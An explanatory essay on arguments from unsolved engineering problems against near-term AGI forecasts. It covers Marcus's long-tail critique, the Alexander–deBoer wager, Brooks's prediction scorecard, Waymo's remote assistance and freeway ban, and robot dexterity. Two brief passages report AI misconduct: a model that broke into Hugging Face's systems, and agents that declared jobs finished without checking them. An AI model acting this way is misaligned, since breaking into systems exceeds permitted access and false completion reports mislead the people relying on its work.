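# Unsolved engineering problems as evidence against near-term AI forecasts

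## What is an objection from engineering failure, and why do skeptics rely on it?

An engineering objection is an argument that a forecast is unlikely because it depends on a specific technical problem that is still unsolved. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the forecast is usually that machines will soon reach some human ability. The problem is usually a visible failure of today's systems, such as misidentifying a strange object on the road, inventing a citation or letting a cup slip from a robot's hand. The natural target is a dated forecast, which names both a milestone and a deadline so that people can score it afterwards. The milestone most often in dispute is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions of AGI differ, and the outcome of the argument often depends on which one is used.

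The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a clear example of this objection in May 2022, the day after Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said publicly that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against that forecast and explained why he expected to win. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a vast number of numerical weights, will not be enough on their own.

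He began with Musk's record. In 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he had said much the same every year since. (Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service in some American cities, well after the dates Musk gave.)

Marcus then attributed the cars' delay to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together are common. Everyday driving yields enormous amounts of data, so a network trained on it copes well with ordinary cases, but each kind of rare event yields very little. Fast progress on ordinary cases therefore gives a misleading impression of how much work remains. A few weeks earlier, for example, a Tesla Model Y that someone had "summoned" to drive over on its own had crashed into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. Marcus said such cases had "no known robust solution", though he did not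 call them unsolvable. He said the field would have to invest in ideas beyond deep learning, the many-layered kind of neural network then dominant, if it wanted AGI within the decade.

Marcus also argued that seeing a color, planning a vacation and understanding a sentence work differently in the mind, so a technique that is good at recognizing objects may be little help with planning or reading. He had been showing audiences the same chart of these abilities for about five years and thought little had changed. Seven years might be too short to invent the missing tools, combine them and get them out of the laboratory.

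He also doubted that anyone had a method for building such a system. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a fault through the program, rule out causes and fix the line responsible. Nobody can trace faults through a neural network this way. Developers instead collect more data, add layers, retrain and test again, and fixing one fault may cause another. The letter ended with terms for the bet, including five tests for 2029. Within a week, other people had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

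The jet is the most memorable part of the letter, but it adds little to the argument, because one crash shows only that one car failed once. The long tail and the lack of a repair method are reasons to expect that kind of failure to persist even when people work on it. An objection from engineering failure needs some such reason, since without one it is only a list of faults.

### The general form

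Without the cars and the jet, Marcus's reasoning has four steps. Let P be a technical problem and T the date in the forecast.

1. The forecast can come true only if somebody solves P by T.
2. P is unsolved today.
3. Nothing now in sight will solve P by T.
4. So the forecast is unlikely.

Sometimes the milestone does not need P at all. Marcus argued that a household robot would need far more than a self-driving car, because every home is different while roads are much alike. That difficulty matters if AGI includes housework, but it matters much less under Scott Alexander's definition. *My AI Opinions* (2026), by Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI already achieved under a still less demanding definition, which an AI could meet by creating a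 briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such systems building an Nvidia at zero.

What a forecast needs also depends on whether it is about capability, reliability or deployment. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability is how often it does the task correctly across repeated tries and varied conditions. Deployment is regular use in the world, with its costs, rules and human support. Suppose a model drafts a sound contract nine times in ten. The bad draft doesn't count against a forecast about capability, but it may refute one about reliability. Whether law firms use the model will depend on what it costs them to catch the bad drafts. Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately. He gives even odds of AGI by 2034, and only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten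 years of being able to do nearly all of them.

One current dispute of this sort is about learning. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) points out that a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so a model that had just broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from it. This is true of those models, but it is much less clear whether AGI requires weights that change while the model runs, since a system can also keep notes and read them back. One of Alexander's reasons for expecting later dates is that such notes may prove a poor substitute for real learning.

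The premise that P is unsolved is often the safest of the four, but it can still fail if the critic tested an old model or set no threshold for "solved." One example is hallucination, when a large language model (LLM) makes a fluent statement that is false or has no source. LLMs are neural networks trained to predict text, and current chatbots are based on them. People also misremember and make things up, so a hallucination rate of zero is a standard no human meets. A critic who never says what rate would count as solved can keep calling the problem unsolved however low the rate falls.

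Tailwind Thinking's *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* (2025) uses a similar word. It dismisses AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, partly because the best models could not "reliably" solve complex puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, even when given the solving procedure. A short computer program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the failure disappears if the model may write and run one. It is fair to ask why models should be forbidden to do this when the forecast is about automated research.

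That possibility also weakens the claim that nothing in sight will solve P. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) compares the model inside it to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The program outside, called the harness, carries out the request on each slip and controls what information goes back in. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way, declaring jobs finished without checking them and forgetting the middle of long ones. Part of the fix was rules in the harness, so someone looking for a solution only in the model's network would have missed it.

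The claim that no solution is in sight depends on what the observer can see. Laboratories do not publish everything, and a well-known method may turn out to work when applied at a larger scale. This claim is the hardest step of the objection to support, and many engineering objections leave it unstated.

Even if the objection's premises all hold, its conclusion may not contradict the forecast. Alexander gives AGI by 2027 a probability of 25%, so a critic who proves it "unlikely" has agreed with him. To disagree, the critic needs to give a lower probability, or at least a reason to think that the forecaster has not already allowed for the unsolved problem. Listing more unsolved problems strengthens the objection less if a single advance could solve several of them together.

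### Not by then, not this way, never

Skeptics draw conclusions of different strength from the same failures. Marcus's 2022 letter mostly supports the weakest, that AGI will not arrive by the stated date. Once that date passes, both sides will know whether this was right, provided they have agreed on what would count as AGI.

"Not with this method" rules out one route to AGI but leaves the date open. The claim has had wide support among researchers. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. A respondent could consistently give that answer and still expect AGI in five years by some other approach.

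A claim about a method is hard to assess because it can be unclear when the method has changed. In March 2022 Marcus called for a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write rules by hand. According to Infobae, he now says that companies have been building such hybrids since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional software, and that they will not admit it. There is evidence of this surrounding software. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming agent, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

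The number of lines of code is a poor guide to which part of an agent does the reasoning, so it is weak evidence that Marcus was right. The Infobae columnist notes that in the expert systems of the 1980s, the hand-written rules held the specialist's knowledge, whereas in an agent the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. If an agent reaches some milestone, Marcus can credit hybrids and the people who trained the model can credit neural networks, because the 2022 claim was too imprecise to settle which of them is right.

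The strongest conclusion is "never", and an unsolved problem alone cannot support it. That conclusion needs an argument that no possible machine could solve P, which a self-driving car crash does not provide. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (2026), says there is a long record of people announcing that AI will never do some particular thing, only for AI to do it later. Marcus is more careful, but readers easily mistake an argument that something won't happen by a certain date for an argument that it will never happen, and skeptics do not always correct them.

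### Why failures and not trend lines

Forecasters tend to argue from trends, while skeptics point to mistakes, partly because mistakes are easy to check. In the talk that R&D World covered, Marcus described models that could not label the parts of an elephant and that drew five hands when he wanted three. Anyone with an account can try the same requests. The successes that companies announce can be much harder to check. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology criticized Google for presenting AI agents' work on an operating system without releasing the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied existing software. But critics choose which failures to show, and a striking example doesn't establish how often the model fails.

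Critics who point to failures also don't need a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman more or less said in the same article that machines are "80% of the way" to human ability, which assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Pointing out that a machine cannot label an elephant requires no such assumption. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, rejects the single scale and argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising errors that few humans would make. This view only partly supports the skeptics. It undermines Brockman's percentage, but it equally undermines the inference from a silly mistake to general stupidity, which is sound for people, whose abilities tend to go together, and much weaker for machines.

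Many of the curves used in AI forecasts plot scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems. Developers can train a system on a benchmark's questions, or on very similar material, and the score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. The choice of questions affects scores just as much. The makers of one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, rejected any question that an AI could already answer, according to a University of Sydney article of January 2026. On its release in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 model 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The low scores resulted from the benchmark's design, so they were no better a measure of general ability than the high ones, and skeptics who distrust benchmarks ought to distrust both.

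Skeptics' last reason for relying on this objection is experience. Marcus says he has heard for a quarter of a century that the problem will be solved next year with a little more data. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus criticized him again that September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), calling this the old prediction with a later date and observing that machines still make things up. The complaint about Musk is fair, but it applies to other forecasters only to the extent that they reason as he does.

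### DeBoer's rule and his wager

The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), turned this distrust into a rule: "Show, don't tell, prove, don't predict." He accepts only demonstrations of what AI can do now, not predictions of what it will do later. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the safest assumption is always that tomorrow will be mostly like today.

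DeBoer's rule goes further than an engineering objection. Marcus tried to explain why certain problems would last, but DeBoer's rule makes that unnecessary by setting aside every forecast, whatever its grounds. The rule protects its users from hype, but it also has them treat good and bad forecasts alike until one comes true, which is often too late for someone deciding what to study or whether to pass a law.

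DeBoer did not quite follow it himself, and to his credit he made a dated forecast, offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy before February 14, 2029. In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy* (2026), deBoer says he chose economic measures because terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. Manifold's prediction market page, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, inflation-adjusted output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official statistics may lose half its jobs.

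Most of these limits are very wide. Unemployment could climb to 17%, for example, without deBoer losing on that count. He told Kling that he made them wide deliberately because unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he did not want to lose because of some other catastrophe. The clause about occupations is the exception. If "category" includes small trades, a collapse in the number of translators would make him lose the bet even if the wider economy carried on as before. Kling and the Manifold traders both gave him about a 60% chance of winning, but Kling expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years.

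Alexander declined the three-year term. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he said he expected AGI in the early 2030s and economic effects a few years after that: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarizes an interview in which deBoer treated the longer window as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a modest one. That would be a good criticism if Alexander had promised upheaval by 2029, but by his own account he had not. The two men disagree about the 2030s, so a bet ending in 2029 could not have shown which of them was right.

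*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 wager with one agreed condition, that American output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner put up $240,000 that it will not. The bet breaks even at a probability of 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%, so MacAskill's side puts the probability above 20% and Moll's side puts it below. But the bet is about deployment, and MacAskill's side could lose even if AI mastered every office task, because companies might be slow to use it.

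### When the claim is that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Nature published an essay by Chen and colleagues arguing that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) quotes their claim that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent. Part of their evidence was a Turing test, in which people converse with a hidden partner and judge whether it is human. Judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

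Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and also published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), they argue that "AGI" originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that later writers have weakened the term until present systems qualify. They say these systems still lack flexibility, generality and reliability.

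Failures are stronger evidence against the claim that AGI is already here than against a forecast. If AGI requires reliability and today's systems are unreliable, then AGI is not here. This argument doesn't need the doubtful premise about what is "in sight", because it doesn't depend on what engineers will achieve later. It does depend on the definition of AGI, and the history of the term supports the reply fairly well. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped bring the term into its current use, had accepted Marcus's 2022 wording, which required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's.

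Other parts of the reply are weaker. It cites an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is itself a forecast, and low productivity gains may reflect slow deployment as easily as missing ability. The reply also argues that the right answer can come from the wrong process. In one comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same final ratings, but where the evidence was thin, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a firm verdict anyway. This is useful evidence of overconfidence, which engineers could try to fix. The argument is much harder to answer as a general principle, because if correct behavior never counts as evidence of intelligence, the objection is no longer about engineering and no engineering success could satisfy the critic.

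### The standard reply

Forecasters seldom deny that AI has these faults. Brockman says that AI still struggles with some very basic tasks, but he still expects AGI within a couple of years. Alexander describes current AI as confused, poor at acting on its own and prone to hallucinate. These forecasters reply that AI's present faults are weak evidence of how quickly it will improve.

To measure speed, they mostly use trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by continuing the past rate of change. The trend they use most is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually half. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes the figures. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) gave the doubling time as five to seven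 months. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The foundation's essay also describes a University of Pennsylvania team that argued the curve was about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and both were on the old trend.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that every such curve flattens eventually, but asks why it should happen now. The essay suggests that people who do not understand what drives a trend use Lindy's Law, by which a process should last about as long again as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, AI has been improving rapidly for seven years. On the simplest version of the law, the chance that this lasts at least *t* more years is 7 / (7 + *t*). For two more years, the chance is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves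 a 22% chance that it stops sooner. Anyone who expects an earlier stop should explain what would cause it.

An engineering objection can be such an account. The same essay cites the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometers an hour since ramjets reached their limit. A good engineer could have foreseen that limit and would have made a better forecast than anyone who just extended the trend. Marcus claims to have this kind of knowledge about the mechanism, while Lindy's Law is meant for people who have none.

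The reply also assumes that P lies on the curve. The usual time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, so it measures capability, while most skeptics' complaints are about reliability. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model has the same small chance of a fatal error at each, and it cannot recover. To succeed half the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.69 / *n* per step, so doubling the horizon means halving the errors per step, which is real progress on reliability. But on the same assumptions, a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would achieve 99% success only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

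Some faults have no measured trend. Alexander's case depends in part on qualities such as situational awareness, a system's grasp of where it is and what is happening around it. He thinks these are improving about as fast as the time horizon, but says this is a subjective impression.

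## What do self-driving cars and robots show?

Skeptics cite self-driving cars more than any other case, because so many people with money at stake named a year and then missed it. Musk's 2015 forecast that self-driving cars were two years away was one of many. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (taxis with no driver) on the road the following year. Carmakers made similar promises. Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces a 2017 chart of twenty such forecasts by major executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by Brooks's count none had come true, on time or late. The forecasts missed their dates even on a looser reading of "self-driving", but the claim that none came true late depends on a strict one.

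Brooks is a roboticist who once ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and helped found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is a useful source because he wrote down dates for his own predictions.

### Why the last few situations take so long

In a 2022 letter, Marcus blamed the delay on the long tail of rare events. The difficulty is mostly that a fleet encounters each of these events so seldom. If a mattress slides off a truck once in a million miles, a fleet that has driven ten million miles has encountered this about ten times, compared with millions of ordinary left turns.

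Now suppose there are a thousand such kinds of event, each rare, and a car meets one of them every thousand miles. If it had a serious crash in just 1% of those encounters, it would have one every 100,000 miles. People do far better. Waymo, the Google spinoff that runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes a human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 4.8 million miles. To match that, the car could have a serious crash in only about one in 4,800 encounters, after seeing ten examples of each kind of event.

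Proving that a car is safe enough is slow for the same reason. Even a fleet with no serious-injury crashes must drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) before its owner can say with 95% confidence that it beats that benchmark. A major software change or a move to a new kind of road makes the earlier miles less relevant.

This arithmetic overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes a car must learn to handle each kind of event separately. A car doesn't have to recognize a mattress to steer around it, and engineers can stage rare events on a test track or in simulation. A car can also stop and call for help when its software is uncertain.

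Brooks probably saw an example of this outside his San Francisco house in November 2025. A delivery truck was stopped on his steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked toward it until it stopped or backed away. After a long pause, it turned partway around, stopped again, and then drove off uphill. He infers that a person had looked through its cameras remotely and told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have understood the scene and turned around without help.

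### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In his labels, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. The outcomes below come mostly from his January 2026 scorecard and from a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

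| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Brooks counts it as correct, because remote staff help the cars |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Brooks called it correct early, in mid-2026 |
| Driverless taxis in one city that pick up and drop off anywhere | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something close; Brooks does not count it |
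| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from van to front door | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts |
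| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

In January 2026, he judged that his predictions had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic". In 2018, many people had thought he was very pessimistic.

The labels make this record look somewhat better than it is. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the thing arrives early, so it counts as correct even if the thing takes a century. For example, Brooks's "NET 2027" prediction for electric cars reaching 30% of sales counts as a success, even though their share was far below that in 2025 and he now calls his date wildly optimistic. He still took a real risk in 2018, when executives were promising driverless cars within a few years, but his "by" dates are a better test of his foresight.

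One of those was the next big thing in AI. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the year. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning. He explains in his own scorecard that they use the same kind of network with many more layers, so a stricter judge would have marked this prediction wrong, or at least doubtful.

By his own account, his clearest miss concerned memory. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he accepted that the part about repeated patterns had come true, since people could talk aloud with ChatGPT and it did not sound canned. But he said it had no memory that it could update, apart from the text of the current conversation. Two years later he gave up on the date. He now thinks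 an LLM would need some form of memory for past episodes, and probably continual changes to the model itself. His assessment was harsh, because chatbots that save notes between conversations were already in wide use, and another judge might have given him partial credit.

### The people behind a driverless taxi

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers achievements that look like something he said would take much longer but depend on human help the companies do not disclose.

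Brooks's whole record on driverless taxis depends on this category. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute funded by car insurers, dates Waymo's public driverless service in Phoenix to 2020. Brooks had predicted that even a restricted service would arrive no earlier than 2021. He has also conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the unrestricted kind, eight years ahead of his date. He wrote in an earlier scorecard that anything arriving before its "no earlier than" year counts against him as too pessimistic, but he marks neither entry that way.

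His reason is that Waymo has three groups of people supporting its cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at camera images and give a car instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go to a stranded car and do small jobs, such as closing a door a passenger left open, for around $20.

Some readers think this is an excuse. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and cited figures Waymo must report to California, which show that its cars drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. Another commenter, who claimed to have worked with such systems, replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, that remote advice does not count as one, and that companies closely guard their figures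 for remote advice. The first commenter had not known this, and agreed that a car needing help every five or ten minutes would not deserve to be called self-driving. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had reportedly needed help about every five miles. Brooks says people believe robotaxis in general need help every few miles, but Waymo has not published a rate.

Brooks did not mention remote help in his 2018 entries, as his critics point out. He replies that everyone then took "self-driving" to mean a car that needed no human input after the passenger named a destination, which is plausible given what the companies were promising. It is fairest to judge his forecast for paid rides separately from his forecast for cars that need no human help. He was wrong by about eight years on paid rides, though he complains that Waymo still chooses where to pick him up, and the other forecast has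 not yet been proved wrong.

In mid-2026, Brooks moved some way toward this by agreeing to count services with remote staff toward his 50-city prediction, though not services with a safety driver in a front seat. He still expected to be right. He assumed that Waymo would end 2026 in ten major cities, but by November it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo would still have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong.

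He seems to rate what machines have done lower than most people do. Vanity doesn't explain his grading very well, because he applied an equally strict standard to conversational agents, where it lost him a point. Readers of his scorecard should allow for this strictness whether a mark favors him or not.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote help also affects how a service fails. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, Fortune (2025) reported, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

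Drivers in the city must treat an intersection with a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars follow this rule but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. This had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a burst of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the jams.

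A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 are waiting. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

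Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said the confirmation step dated from its cautious early days, and that it would now give the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In Brooks's view, Waymo had left a debugging feature in a large public service, had too few people to support it, and was going to solve the problem by removing the feature.

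On either account, the cars could mostly handle a dark signal. The weak point was the backup of calling a person, which works when rare events affect one car at a time, but the blackout affected all of them at once. An earthquake would do the same, and Brooks notes that it might also take down the phone network and leave police and firefighters with no time for stranded taxis. Better information about power cuts would not help much with that. Crowds heading for the fireworks on July 4, 2026, led to another failure in which, by his account, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north side of the city.

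### Half a million rides a week, but no freeways

By November 2026, Waymo was a large business by 2018 standards. In a statement that month, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the company said it was providing more than half a million trips a week.

Waymo's safety record is good. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or roughly 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

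Those are the company's own calculations, but the insurers' institute found much the same in older data. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where there was little data.

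Jacobs points out some limits of the comparison in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes do less harm. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the study does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. These limits make the size of Waymo's advantage uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

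Neither comparison includes freeways, which have gone much worse. In August 2025 Musk said that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways" because readings from their different sensors could conflict. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public three months later, as IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) recounts, and Musk congratulated the company. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, was more careful, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A Waymo engineering director noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

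On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles for a software update, and began returning to freeways in late July. On November 5, three cars entered another closed construction zone, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on November 11. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents and that the cars hit nothing.

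The ban provides little support for Musk's theory about sensors, because the recall filing blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone at all. The episode better supports Marcus's complaint about repairs, since the first fix lasted little more than three months. A car that can't interpret a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous, so Waymo's usual backup is less useful there.

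Other rare situations became apparent only after the service had spread. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall over cars that passed stopped school buses, and a pause in service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

### Right about the date, wrong about the taxi

The long-tail objection did very well as an argument about dates. People who used it to doubt Musk's self-driving forecasts in 2015 or 2019 were right, and for roughly the right reason.

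The argument that unsolved engineering problems would keep driverless taxis from working turned out to be wrong. Some skeptics claimed too early that they had been proved right. Cruise suspended its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. In January 2024, the L.A. Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described skeptics of robotaxis as "ultimately validated". General Motors closed Cruise at the end of 2024, but Waymo kept growing.

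The first step of the objection, that the forecast can come true only if somebody solves the problem, was mistaken. Waymo never solved the long tail of rare driving situations. It shortened the tail by operating only in areas it had mapped, and at first only on surface streets. It fitted each car with five laser scanners, six radars and 29 cameras, and paid people to handle much of what was left. A skeptic in 2018 could have been entirely right about the state of machine learning and still have missed this, because Waymo's approach depended partly on staffing.

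The objection still holds against what the executives first promised, a car that a family could own and send anywhere. The insurers' institute confirms that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. It is also unclear whether the taxis can make money. In January 2023 Brooks thought they were "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Three years later he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, before the cost of the cars and the people who look after them. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the taxis become profitable.

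### Hands and touch

Forecasts for humanoid robots are now at least as bold as those for self-driving cars were. Musk has said Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. The head of another company expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Investors who expect two-legged robots to take over most human jobs within two years have asked Brooks why his company makes warehouse robots with wheels.

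Brooks answers with a more specific engineering objection than most. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts with three great successes of machine learning: speech-to-text, image labeling, and LLMs. Brooks says that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task, though people often describe these systems as learning from raw data alone. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, a technique from telephone engineering. Image systems used a network structure, modeled on the visual cortex, that recognizes a cat equally well in any part of the picture. LLMs receive text already cut into common words and parts of words.

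People have spent more than a century learning to record, send and replay sound and pictures, but nobody can do this with what a hand feels. Hands depend on touch, and each one has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took her about four times as long.

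Yet Tesla and a rival, Figure, planned to train their robots mainly on videos of people doing chores. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing, because the usual method links current sensor readings to what the robot should do now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expects both criticisms to hold for at least ten years. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

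The argument about touch is good, but a similar argument about language turned out to be wrong. LLMs mastered language from text alone, which many skeptics had said was impossible because words refer to things that a machine has never seen or felt. Brooks admits that their success surprised him. A reader of the essay raised this precedent and asked whether enough video might teach robots dexterity in the same way. The same reader gave the best reply, which is that there is no internet full of recorded dexterity to train on. Also, a chatbot that makes a mistake can try again, but a robot may have already injured someone.

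The claim about engineered inputs is also weaker for images than for speech, since a grid of pixels is close to what a camera's sensor delivers. And the lack of touch data may be temporary. A group at MIT has built a glove that carries a robot hand alongside the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches. Brooks praises this work, so he objects to companies that rely on ordinary cameras, and a company could meet his objection by adding touch sensors.

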